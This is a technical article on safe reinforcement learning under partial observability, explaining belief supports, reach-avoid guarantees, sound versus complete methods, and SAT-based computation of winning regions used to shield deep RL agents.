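# Safe reinforcement learning under partial observability: what sound but incomplete methods guarantee and what they cost

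## Hidden states, safety, and what "sound" and "complete" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, its environment changes, and the agent receives an observation and a number called the reward. The agent chooses each action using a policy, a rule based on what it has observed and done so far. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network. Safe reinforcement learning also requires that some states of the environment, such as a collision, never occur or occur only rarely, which maximizing reward does not by itself ensure. In the strictest version, this requirement also holds during training, when an ordinary agent tries many of its actions at random.

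Often the agent cannot see everything that matters. A robot's sensors are noisy, a doctor treats a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, and a dialogue system has to guess what a speaker meant. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) lists all three among the uses of planning under partial observability. Two situations that call for different actions can look the same, so the latest observation alone is a poor basis for action and the agent needs a memory.

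A learned policy is usually given a memory by a recurrent neural network. The network keeps a vector of numbers and updates it at every step using the latest observation. It computes the action from the updated vector, so an early observation can influence actions long afterwards. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) notes that such networks can produce high-quality policies given enough data, but do not guarantee safety during or after learning.

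Formal methods take a mathematical model of the environment and compute whether a given policy meets a stated requirement, or whether any policy can. The resulting proof applies only to the model, which someone has to write first. The computation also tends to grow very fast with the model's size.

### States, beliefs and supports

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Carr and colleagues define it as a tuple (S, I, Act, O, Z, P, R):

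- S is a finite set of states, and I(s) is the probability that the agent starts in state s.
- Act is a finite set of actions, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to state s′ after action a in state s.
- Z is the finite set of things the agent can observe, and in state s it receives observation z with probability O(z | s).
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state, drawn from P, depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees the observation z but never the state s. If the observation always identifies the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), which is far easier to analyse.

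An agent that knows the model can summarise its whole history in a belief, the probability it should give each state. Suppose its belief is b, it takes action a and then observes z. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(z | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s) / N

The sum gives the probability of reaching each state s′ after the action. The factor O(z | s′) then gives more weight to states that fit the observation better, and dividing by N, the total probability of observing z, makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if a door is equally likely to be open or closed, and a sensor reports "open" for 80% of open doors and 30% of closed ones, then one report of "open" raises the belief that the door is open from 0.5 to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73.

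The belief support leaves the probabilities out. It is the set of states the agent could be in, and its update is simpler:

B′ = { s′ : O(z | s′) > 0 and P(s′ | s, a) > 0 for some s in B }

In the door example, the support is {open, closed} both before and after the report. It would shrink only if the sensor never mistook a closed door for an open one. The support is therefore a much cruder summary than the belief, but it has two advantages. A POMDP with n states has at most 2ⁿ − 1 supports but infinitely many beliefs, and the agent can track the support without knowing any probabilities, as long as it knows which transitions and observations are possible.

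### Why the support is enough for reach-avoid

A reach-avoid specification names a set AVOID of bad states and a set REACH of goal states. A policy meets it from a belief b if the agent enters AVOID with probability zero and eventually enters REACH with probability one. Probability one is slightly weaker than certainty. An agent that must toss heads to leave a room could toss tails forever, but that sequence has probability zero, so the agent leaves "almost surely".

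For specifications of this kind the probabilities inside the belief do not matter. Junges, Jansen and Seshia (2020), in *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs*, state this as a lemma: if some policy meets the specification from one belief, some policy meets it from every belief with the same support. The reason is short. Under a fixed policy, the probability of disaster from b is a weighted average over the possible starting states:

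Pr(AVOID from b) = Σₛ b(s) · Pr(AVOID from s)

An average of non-negative numbers is zero only if every number with positive weight is zero, and it stays zero if those weights change but remain positive. Similarly, the average probability of reaching the goal is one only if the probability is one from every state in the support. For a requirement such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.9", however, the weights can determine whether the average is high enough.

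As a result, an infinite problem about beliefs becomes a finite one about supports, which ordinary MDP algorithms can solve, and the model's builder only has to specify which transitions are possible. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) calls a model with only this information a partial model.

The lemma does not extend far beyond reach-avoid objectives. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) gives a four-state counterexample for the weaker requirement of staying safe with positive probability. The system moves to state 1 or state 2, and the agent cannot observe which. State 1 can lead to a visible failure, but state 2 is always safe, so the system has some chance of staying safe forever. In the model built from supports, however, the support {1, 2} can lead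 to failure at every step, so failure eventually occurs with probability one. State 2 becomes more likely the longer the system runs without failing, but the support does not record probabilities.

### What each answer proves

A search method takes a model and a specification and returns either a policy or the answer "none found". The method is sound if every policy it returns meets the specification in the model. It is complete if it returns a policy whenever some policy meets the specification.

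If a sound method returns "safe policy found", the policy is safe in the model. Whether it is also safe in the world depends on how well the model matches the world. For example, if the floor can be slippery but the model has no transition for slipping, the proof does not cover a slip.

A result of "none found" is harder to interpret. If the method is complete, the result proves that no safe policy exists, and the designer has to change the problem, for example by adding a better sensor or setting a more modest goal. If the method is sound but incomplete, the result shows only that the method did not find a safe policy. Some other checks are conclusive only when they rule out a safe policy. One such check assumes that the agent can see the true state at every step. If no policy is safe under that assumption, none is safe for an agent with worse sensors, but finding a safe policy under it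 does not prove that the real agent has one.

A small example, similar to one that Carr and colleagues sketch, shows how a sound method can miss a safe policy that exists. An agent starts in a corridor and sees a light, which is red or blue with equal probability. It then moves to a junction, where it can no longer see the light. If the light was red, left leads to the goal and right leads to a crash. If it was blue, the outcomes are swapped. The junction looks the same in both cases.

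A memoryless policy chooses its action from the current observation alone, so at the junction it goes left with the same probability p whether the light was red or blue. It crashes with probability 1 − p after red and p after blue. Its overall chance of a crash is ½(1 − p) + ½p, which is ½ for every p, so randomising does not help. A policy with one bit of memory can store 0 after red and 1 after blue, then go left on 0 and right on 1, which reduces the chance of a crash to zero. The belief support would work equally well as memory, because after red it contains only the junction state in which left is safe.

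*A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) presents a method to which this could happen. The method encodes whether a memoryless policy can reach the goal with probability one as a logical formula, then passes it to a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. The formula requires the same choice of actions in any two states with the same observation, and a path to the goal from every state the policy can reach. At the junction, any permitted action makes the crash state reachable, and no path leads out of a crash, so the formula has no solution. If the formula allows paths as long as the number of states, the lack of a solution proves that no memoryless policy works. A policy with memory may still work, and the paper extends the formula to search for those as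 well, a few memory states at a time.

The two terms also apply to a shield, a filter that blocks actions not certified as safe. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) defines both properties for agents that see the full state. A shield is sound if every policy is safe once the shield has corrected it, and complete if it leaves every safe policy unchanged. A shield can be both when the requirement is that the agent never reaches a bad state. When the requirement is instead that the probability of reaching a bad state must not exceed a bound strictly between zero and one, some models have no shield that is both.

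Their proof needs only five states. The agent enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the specification allows the agent to die with probability up to one half. A complete shield must therefore allow a policy that takes the fatal action only in room 1, and also one that takes it only in room 2. But when the agent is in one room, the shield has no evidence of what it would have done in the other, so it also allows a policy that takes the fatal action in both rooms, under which the agent is certain to die.

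### What no algorithm can do, and what takes exponential time

Unlike the incompleteness in the junction example, some incompleteness is unavoidable because the question is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly for every input, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved results of this kind for planning in POMDPs over an unlimited horizon. Computing a policy with the highest expected reward is undecidable in general, even when the whole model is known. The best probability of eventually reaching a goal is also impossible to compute in general, or even to approximate. Fijalkow and colleagues state that no algorithm can tell in general whether that probability is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold.

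The severity of the problem depends on the objective. Many applications discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below one, so distant rewards hardly count. With γ = 0.95 and rewards between zero and one, everything after step 200 contributes less than 0.001. An algorithm can therefore stop at a finite horizon and still approximate the optimum to any desired accuracy, though perhaps very slowly. The objective of eventually reaching a goal has no such cut-off.

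The best achievable probability of staying safe is easier to approximate than that of reaching a goal. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in every finite POMDP, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable probability of avoiding the bad states forever to any precision. The algorithm computes rising lower bounds and falling upper bounds that converge to this probability.

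Reach-avoid specifications with probabilities of exactly zero and one are decidable because of the lemma on supports. The textbook procedure builds the MDP whose states are the supports and solves it with graph algorithms. These algorithms are fast relative to the size of the graph, but the graph is exponentially large. A model with 30 states can have about a billion supports. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in a 2009 paper that a policy sometimes needs a number of memory states exponential in the size of the model, and that this many is always enough.

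Small changes to the question can change whether it is decidable. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) collects the known results and adds new ones for revealing POMDPs, in which every move has some chance of revealing the agent's exact new state.

| Question | Any POMDP | Revealing POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Can a policy reach the goal with probability one? | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential time |
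| Can policies come arbitrarily close to probability one? | Undecidable | Exponential time |
| What is the best probability, approximately? | Undecidable | Exponential time |
| Can a policy meet a long-run goal with probability one? | Undecidable | EXPTIME-complete |

The long-run (ω-regular) goals in the last row concern endless behaviour, such as "return to the charger again and again" or "from some point on, never enter the corridor". *Revelations* (Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2024) examines when the supports carry enough information for these goals too. In general they do not, and an analysis of the supports can err in both directions. The paper traces these errors to uncertainty that accumulates without limit, and defines two classes of POMDP in which it cannot. In a weakly revealing POMDP, the support shrinks to a single state infinitely often, with probability one, whatever the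 agent does. In a strongly revealing POMDP, the class in the table, every possible move can come with a signal that identifies the new state. For the strongly revealing class, solving the MDP of supports is a sound and complete method for every long-run goal. For the weakly revealing class, it is sound and complete only for the simpler goals, and the other goals remain undecidable.

Few real sensors have a guaranteed chance of revealing the exact state, so the class may look artificial. Belly and colleagues conjecture that revelation is common in practice, for example in systems that occasionally reset visibly, but they leave the question to later work. Their method is also useful outside the class. Any POMDP can be altered so that each move has a small chance of revealing the state. The extra information can only help the agent, so if no policy meets the goal with probability one in the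 altered model, none does in the original. If such a policy does exist in the altered model, the original may still have none. This check also detects more impossible cases than assuming that the agent sees the full state.

Fijalkow and colleagues found another class to which the limits don't apply, called posterior-deterministic POMDPs. Once an agent knows the state in one of these models, it will know every later state, because the current state, the action and the next observation determine the next state. The light-and-junction model belongs to this class. The researchers' algorithm for the class approximates the best probability of reaching the goal, but it takes triply exponential time, so for now the result shows only that approximation is possible in principle.

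### Forced and chosen incompleteness

It is undecidable whether some policy reaches the goal with probability above 2/3. Any program that always halts and never wrongly certifies a policy must therefore be incomplete, meaning that on some models it misses a policy that exists. A program that may run forever can find such a policy whenever one exists. If any policy passes the 2/3 mark, some policy passes it within a finite number of steps, so a search over longer and longer horizons will find it. But no program can recognise every case in which no such policy exists.

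For reach-avoid specifications, a complete method exists, so a designer who uses an incomplete one has chosen it, nearly always for speed. Searching for memoryless policies is NP-complete, and SAT solvers often work well on such problems in practice, while searching over all policies is EXPTIME-complete. Junges and colleagues describe their algorithm for computing sets of safe situations as "sound, but not complete by itself". They add that it becomes complete if the user lets it search for policies with more and more memory and accepts that it will handle smaller models. When an incomplete search finds no safe policy, the reason may only be that nobody ran the longer search.

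Some methods consider only a restricted class of policies and are complete within that class. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, consider only policies with finite memory. Deciding whether a finite-memory policy can meet a long-run goal with probability one is EXPTIME-complete, but the problem is undecidable when all policies are allowed.

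Restricting the agent to finite memory rules out some goals that it could otherwise meet. Belly and colleagues give a model in which the agent plays infinitely many rounds, and in each round it may wait for a signal to repeat before it commits. After n repetitions, the chance of a mistake is 1/2ⁿ. An agent that waits longer in each round than in the last makes only finitely many mistakes, with probability one, and so meets its goal. An agent with finite memory can count only up to some limit, so its chance of a mistake never falls below a fixed level and it keeps making mistakes. Any controller that runs on a real machine has finite memory, so this loss may not matter to a designer.

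The two-room argument of Heck and colleagues concerns whether a shield exists, rather than whether one can be computed. For an intermediate probability, no shield is both sound and complete, so unlimited computing power would not produce one.

### Four kinds of promise

"Safe" can mean four different things in this field. The junction example shows how much they differ if we change the odds so that the light is red 99 times in 100.

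The strictest guarantee is that the probability of reaching a bad state is zero. The policy with one bit of memory satisfies it at both the old and new odds, and would at any others, because the guarantee depends only on which transitions are possible. This guarantee is also the one that is most often impossible to achieve. If every hour of operation carries some small risk that no policy can remove, and the risk does not fade, failure is certain over an unlimited time. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) gives this reason for instead bounding the probability of failure over a finite run, with an aircraft that taxis by itself as the example.

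A weaker guarantee is a probability computed from the model. The memoryless policy "always go left" crashes exactly when the light was blue, so its computed crash probability is 0.01. This figure is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. If blue lights actually make up 5% of cases, the true risk is five times the computed one, and the calculation would not reveal the error.

When the probabilities are unknown, a guarantee can be based on data instead, and it then holds with a stated statistical confidence. The usual form is the PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) defines it for learning algorithms as follows. After a stated number of episodes, the algorithm outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best. A safety guarantee can take the same form. Suppose a fixed policy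 completes 299 independent test runs without a crash. If its true crash probability were 1% or more, the chance of seeing no crashes would be less than 5%, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. The tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the crash probability is below 1%, but only for conditions like those of the test.

The weakest guarantee concerns the average. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, and a designer can discourage crashes by penalising them. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 1, a crash carries a penalty of 10, and seeing the light now requires a detour that reduces the reward by 0.2. The careful policy earns 0.8, while "always go left" earns 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, so a perfect learner will skip the detour and crash once in a hundred runs. Any penalty above 19 would make the careful policy better. But if blue lights were one in a thousand, the penalty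 would have to exceed 199, so a designer who does not know the odds cannot tell how large to make it.

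## Computing a set of safe situations with a SAT solver

A reinforcement learning agent tries many different actions, so proving that one fixed policy is safe does not make training safe. Junges and colleagues compute a set of situations from which the agent can still meet a reach-avoid specification. While the agent stays inside the set, it never enters a bad state and can still reach the goal. A shield can keep it there by blocking every action that might lead out of the set.

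The method of Junges and colleagues builds on the SAT-based search of Chatterjee and colleagues, which looks for a single policy with little or no memory. The newer method runs a similar search many times, and each run can reuse the policies that earlier runs found.

### Winning regions

The situations are belief supports. A support is winning if some policy meets the specification from it. A winning region is any set of winning supports, and the maximal winning region contains all winning supports.

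Junges and colleagues assume that a given state always produces the same observation, so all the states in a support share an observation. A modeller can still represent a noisy sensor by making its reading part of the state, but this makes the model larger. Each group of n states that share an observation then has 2ⁿ − 1 supports, and the total for the model is the sum over these groups.

Every non-empty subset of a winning support is also winning, because a policy that wins from a support wins from each state in it. An algorithm therefore only has to store the largest winning supports.

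The union of two winning supports is not always winning. At the junction in the earlier example, the agent wins from either state if it knows which one it is in, but otherwise has no safe move. The algorithm relies on the fact that the union is winning if a single policy wins from both supports.

For a shield, the region also has to be "productive": from every support in it, some sequence of actions can lead to the goal, and no action in the sequence can take the agent out of the region, whatever it observes next. An agent that picks at random among the actions that keep it inside such a region reaches the goal with probability one. If the region has N supports, the goal is never more than N steps away, so the agent has at least a fixed positive chance p of reaching it in any N steps. The chance that it fails in m such stretches in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵐ, which shrinks to zero as m grows.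 An agent that repeats one harmless action forever would still avoid the bad states, but it might never reach the goal.

Even the maximal region leaves out some situations that a designer might accept. Belly and colleagues show that this loss is limited when the only requirement is to avoid bad states. If policies can make the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to one, then some policy makes it exactly one, so outside the region every policy carries at least some fixed, positive risk. But when the requirement is to reach a goal, a support outside the region may allow policies that succeed with probability 0.99, 0.999, and so on, but none that succeeds with probability one.

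### The one-shot search

Junges and colleagues call the search for a single policy the one-shot approach. It turns the question "is there a memoryless policy that wins from this support?" into a logical formula with three groups of true-or-false variables:

- A(z, a) is true if the policy may take action a when the agent observes z.
- C(s) is true if the agent can reach state s under the policy.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy leaves open a path of at most j steps from s to the goal. The number j is called a rank, and the user chooses its upper limit k.

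The encoding has no variables for action probabilities, because all that matters here is whether each probability is zero or positive. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that if any memoryless policy wins, one that chooses with equal probability among its permitted actions also wins.

The formula joins six constraints, given here in the slightly adapted version of Junges and colleagues:

1. C(s) is true for every state s in the starting support.
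2. For every observation, the policy permits at least one action.
3. C(s) is false for every bad state s.
4. If the agent can reach s and the policy permits action a there, then C(s′) is true for every state s′ that a can lead to.
5. If the agent can reach s, and s is not a goal state, then P(s, k) is true.
6. P(s, 0) is true only for goal states. For any other state, P(s, j) is true exactly when some permitted action can lead to some state s′ for which P(s′, j − 1) is true.

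Constraints 3 and 4 ensure safety by covering every possible outcome of every permitted action. To ensure progress, constraints 5 and 6 require only one path to the goal from each state the agent can reach. One path is enough because an agent that has bad luck can still reach the goal from wherever it ends up. Chatterjee and colleagues contrast this with contingent planning, which requires every path to reach the goal, as if an adversary chose the random outcomes. A contingent planner would find no plan for the agent that must toss heads to leave a room.

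With |S| states and |A| actions, the number of variables grows as |S|·|A| + |S|·k and the number of clauses as |S|²·|A|·k. A solution for any k yields a winning policy, but failing to find one is conclusive only when k reaches |S|. A user therefore starts with a small k and raises it if the solver finds no solution.

For policies with memory, the formula describes pairs of a state and a memory value, and extra variables describe how the memory changes. With μ memory values, the number of clauses grows as μ²·k, and k may have to be as large as |S|·μ. So in the worst case, doubling the number of memory values makes the formula eight times as long.

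Chatterjee and colleagues compared the search with an earlier algorithm that constructs the supports explicitly. In their Hallway problems, a robot that senses only the walls next to it has to cross a grid with traps without knowing exactly where it starts. On the smallest model, which has 3,573 states, the explicit algorithm took 129 seconds, while the SAT solver found a policy with two memory states in 0.6 seconds. The explicit algorithm exceeded the 30-minute limit on every larger Hallway model. The SAT solver finished the model with 39,273 states in 19 minutes but ran out of time on the one with 47,581.

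The paper also reports that no memoryless policy wins in Hallway, and that a second family, Escape, needs five memory states because four are too few. These negative results are less secure than the positive ones because the solver ran with k between 8 and 50, far below the value that the theorem requires for models of this size. Chatterjee and colleagues based their choice of k on the number of memory states and the diameter of the graph (the longest of the shortest routes between two states). But a policy that forbids some moves can force the agent onto a route longer than the diameter.

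Junges and colleagues wanted to remove three limitations of the search. The user has to guess μ and k in advance, the search is practical only if small values suffice, and it returns one policy for one starting support. A shield built from that policy would keep a learner away from large parts of the environment.

### Shortcuts

Their main idea is to turn each policy that the solver finds into a new action. They illustrate it with the cheese maze, a standard test problem with eleven cells:

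```
1    2    3    4    5
6         7         8
9        10        11
```

The agent can move between neighbouring cells and sees only which directions are open. Cells 6, 7 and 8 therefore look the same, and so do cells 2 and 4. The goal is cell 10, and cells 9 and 11 are bad.

Suppose the agent starts in one of the top corners, so its support is either {1} or {5}. A single memoryless policy wins from both. The agent moves inwards from the corner, and in cells 2 and 4 it goes east or west at random. It may return to the corner several times, but it reaches cell 3 with probability one. From there it goes south to 7 and then to 10. It never visits cells 6 and 8, so going south is safe whenever only north and south are open.

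No memoryless policy wins from the support {6, 8}. The agent must first go north, because south leads to 9 or 11. But cell 7 looks the same, so the agent would have to go north there too and would never reach the goal. If the policy permitted both directions, the agent could end up in a bad cell on its first move.

The algorithm adds the first policy to the model as an action, called a shortcut. The shortcut leads straight to the goal from any state where that policy wins, and straight to a bad state from any other. The solver then finds a memoryless policy for {6, 8}, which is to go north and then take the shortcut. In the real maze, taking the shortcut means following the first policy from then on. The agent goes north in the side column and later south in the middle one, although the two cells look the same. It only has to remember whether it has switched to the first policy.

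The same policy wins from {6, 7, 8}, because going north from cell 7 leads to cell 3, where the first policy also wins. An agent that does not know which column it is in can find out by going north. The maze has 20 supports, and the two policies cover the 14 winning ones. The other six contain cell 9 or cell 11.

A shortcut succeeds only where a winning policy already exists, so adding one does not change which supports are winning. But it enlarges the set of supports from which a memoryless policy wins, and the solver is good at finding memoryless policies.

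### Growing the region

The algorithm starts with a region that contains only goal states. It then uses the solver to look for a policy that wins from at least one support that is not a subset of any stored one. If the solver finds one, the algorithm collects, for each observation, the states with that observation that the policy can reach. The same policy wins from all the states collected for an observation, so together they form a winning support. The algorithm stores each such support, adds the shortcut and runs the solver again. It stops when the solver finds no such policy, which must happen eventually because the number of supports is finite.

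Two changes to the one-shot formula make this practical. The first removes the limit k by replacing the variables P(s, j) with a number R(s) for each state s. Every non-goal state that the agent can reach must have a permitted action that can lead to a state with a smaller number. A path along which the numbers keep falling never revisits a state, so it must end at the goal, however long it is. The formula now contains comparisons between numbers as well as true/false variables, so solving it requires an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver.

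The second change handles cases where the agent must act differently in two consecutive states that look the same. For example, a lock might have two hidden positions. In position 1 the agent must press A, which moves the lock to position 2, where the agent must press B to open the door. Any wrong press sets off an alarm, which counts as a bad state. The first search adds the support {2}, from which the agent wins by pressing B. From {1} the agent should press A and then take the shortcut. But the positions look the same, so a memoryless policy that permits both actions also permits the shortcut in position 1, where it leads to the alarm.

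The final version of the formula therefore allows the agent to take one action and then switch to a stored policy. The agent may be in any of several states after that action, and the formula assigns the same stored policy to states that look the same. That policy must win from all of them. This is enough to add {1} to the region. Junges and colleagues build the rule into the formula, so they no longer have to add new actions to the model.

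Three techniques also reduce the number of solver calls and the computation each one needs. Fast graph algorithms first settle the easy cases, such as states from which even an agent with perfect sight would risk disaster. Each time the solver finds a new policy, the algorithm keeps that policy's choices fixed and checks whether the policy also wins from more states. The solver also keeps the unchanged parts of the formula between calls.

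The region is sound after every round. At the start it contains only goal states. Each new policy either leads to the goal or takes the agent into a support for which the algorithm already has a winning policy. A user can therefore stop the program at any time and use the region computed so far, which may omit some winning supports but contains no losing ones. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) describes a planner that runs the algorithm until it terminates and then stores only the region. Before the planner allows an action, it checks that every support the action could lead to is in the region.

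### Why the search can stop too early

The algorithm fails after a small change to the lock. Suppose pressing B in position 2 opens the door only half the time and otherwise returns the lock to position 1. An agent that starts in position 1 can still win by pressing A and B in turn, because it always knows the lock's position and the door eventually opens with probability one.

The algorithm stops with only the open door in its region, although the supports {1} and {2} are also winning. Pressing B from {2} may lead to {1}, and pressing A from {1} leads to {2}, so the algorithm would add either support if it already had the other. It cannot add both at once with a memoryless policy, because the policy would have to permit A and B in both positions.

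A procedure that started with all supports and discarded those from which the agent cannot avoid disaster or cannot reach the goal would not have this problem, because it would never discard {1} or {2}. The maximal winning region is a greatest fixpoint, the largest set that such a procedure leaves unchanged. Junges and colleagues instead approach it from below, because their solver can add a support once it finds one policy that wins from it. Discarding a support would require showing that no policy wins from it, and the number of possible policies is doubly exponential in the size of the model.

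Giving the agent memory solves the problem of the modified lock. With one bit of memory, the model contains two copies of each state, one for each value of the bit, and the agent can see the bit. The agent can then press A when the bit is 0, press B when it is 1, and flip the bit each time. This policy is memoryless in the larger model, so the solver can find it.

In general, using m memory states makes the model m times larger. Some policies need exponentially many memory states, so making the algorithm complete by adding memory can cancel its advantage over checking all supports.

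### Checking every support

Junges and colleagues also implemented a complete method for comparison. It gives the model checker Storm a description of the whole belief-support model, and Storm computes the maximal winning region exactly.

A table of all the supports would be far too large, so the description is symbolic. It represents a support as a string of bits, one for each state, and splits each step into two parts. The first part selects an action and an observation that could follow it. The second part applies the support update for that action and observation to all the bits at once. Storm stores the result as a decision diagram, a graph that merges repeated patterns and can sometimes represent a very large set in little memory.

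### Results on twelve grid problems

The experiments used six kinds of problem on an N × N grid, with two sizes of each:

- **Rocks.** The grid contains two rocks, each either valuable or dangerous. The agent can find out which by sampling a rock from a neighbouring cell. It has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone without ever collecting a dangerous one.
- **Refuel.** A rover travels from one corner to another around an obstacle on the diagonal. Each move uses energy, and the rover can recharge at stations up to a capacity E. It has only noisy information about its position and battery.
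- **Evade.** A robot has to reach a destination without being caught by a faster agent. It sees up to a distance R, but can scan the whole grid if it gives up a move. Only the robot can enter a certain safe area.
- **Avoid.** A robot keeps its distance from agents that patrol fixed routes at uncertain speeds, so it knows their positions only in part.
- **Intercept.** A robot has to meet another agent before that agent leaves the grid through one of two exits. It sees up to a distance R and can also watch a corridor in the centre.
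- **Obstacle.** The agent has to find the exit of a grid with fixed traps. Its starting position and its movements are uncertain, and it observes only whether its current cell is a trap or the exit.

All programs ran on one core of a laptop, with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory. In the table, times are in seconds, and the numbers after a problem's name are N and, if there is a second, E or R. "Full region" is the time until the algorithm of Junges and colleagues stopped by itself, and "first policy" is the time until it had a policy for the starting support. The one-shot times are for the best settings of memory and k they found by hand.

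| Problem | States | Supports | Supports in region | Full region | First policy | One-shot, tuned | All supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | none found | out of time |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel 7, 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | 3 | 2 | under 1 | out of memory |
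| Evade 6, 2 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | out of time |
| Evade 7, 2 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | out of time |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | out of time |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | out of time |
| Intercept 7, 1 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | 116 | 11 | 8 | out of time |
| Intercept 7, 2 | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | 86 | 2 | 1 | out of time |
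| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 2 | under 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | out of memory |

The tuned one-shot search was often as good as the new algorithm at finding a single policy. It was faster on Evade and Intercept, and slower on Rocks, Avoid and the larger Obstacle problem. But these times exclude the work of finding the settings, and the search does much worse with poor ones. When Junges and colleagues ran it with two memory states and k = 30 on all twelve problems, it solved only four. Six runs exceeded the time limit, and the two Obstacle problems have no policy within those settings, since the tuned searches needed six and five memory states there. The new algorithm needed no memory setting because shortcuts provided the memory, and it found a policy for each Obstacle problem in under a second, after 10 and 12 rounds.

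After the first policy is found, further rounds can greatly enlarge the region, which gives an agent more freedom. On the larger Avoid problem, the region contained about 7 × 10¹⁰ supports after 40 seconds and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ when the algorithm stopped. In simulations, agents that moved at random inside these regions, unlike random agents without a shield, never entered a bad state and always reached the goal, though often after many steps.

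Checking all supports finished on only three problems, all with fewer than 350 states: Rocks 4, Obstacle 6 and Refuel 6, 8. On these it was slower by a factor of between 3 and about 36. The number of states seems to have mattered more than the number of supports, because the check ran out of time on the smaller Evade problem, which has far fewer supports than Refuel 6, 8 but more than 4,000 states.

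Junges and colleagues report that their algorithm found the maximal regions on their benchmarks, so its incompleteness had no measurable effect in these tests. But they could compare its regions with the maximal ones only on the three problems where the complete method finished, which are among the smallest. These results don't show how often larger problems contain something like the modified lock, where the agent has to alternate between actions while its observations stay the same and bad luck can send it back to the start.

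For the other nine problems, the region sizes do not show whether the algorithm missed any winning supports. In five of them (Rocks 6 and both sizes of Evade and Avoid), the region contains most or all of the supports, but these counts can mislead. The total for Rocks 6 is 2⁸⁶ to two digits, which suggests that 86 states share one observation and that nearly all the supports counted are subsets of that group. The region could lack every support for the other 73 observations and the table would look the same. In the remaining four problems, the region is a small part of the total, about one support in 700,000 for Intercept 7, 1. Most of the supports outside the region may well be losing, but the counts do not show how many are winning supports that the algorithm missed.

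Some of these gaps may be easy to close. Two of the nine runs failed because they reached the 6 GB memory limit, and a machine with more memory would allow a higher limit. The grid problems are available for use with Storm, according to *Analysis for POMDPs*, Junges's web page on this line of work.

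## Training deep reinforcement learning agents behind a shield

In a 2023 AAAI paper, Carr and colleagues combined shields with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms and asked whether training stays safe, whether the agents learn faster or slower, and whether an agent trained behind a shield can later do without it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) had already described a shield that lists the safe actions at every step and lets the agent pick from the list. Carr and colleagues extended the idea to deep learning agents that see only part of the state, using the winning regions that Junges and colleagues compute with a solver.

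### One decision behind the shield

The shield is a function ν that gives a set of allowed actions for each belief support B. For a winning region W, it is

ν(B) = { a : every support that can follow B after action a is in W }

"Can follow" covers every observation the agent might receive after the action. Checking only one step ahead is enough because every support in W has a winning policy.

Each decision takes four steps:

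1. A program called the state estimator updates the belief support from the last action and the new observation.
2. The shield looks up the actions that it allows for this support.
3. The shield masks all other actions. The network gives each action a a score l(a), and a formula called softmax normally turns the scores of all actions into probabilities. With the mask, the sum in the formula runs over the allowed actions only, so π(a) = exp(l(a)) / Σ exp(l(b)) for b in ν(B), and every blocked action has probability zero.
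4. The network chooses among the allowed actions according to these probabilities. An algorithm that estimates the value of each action takes the allowed action with the highest estimate instead, apart from occasional random choices.

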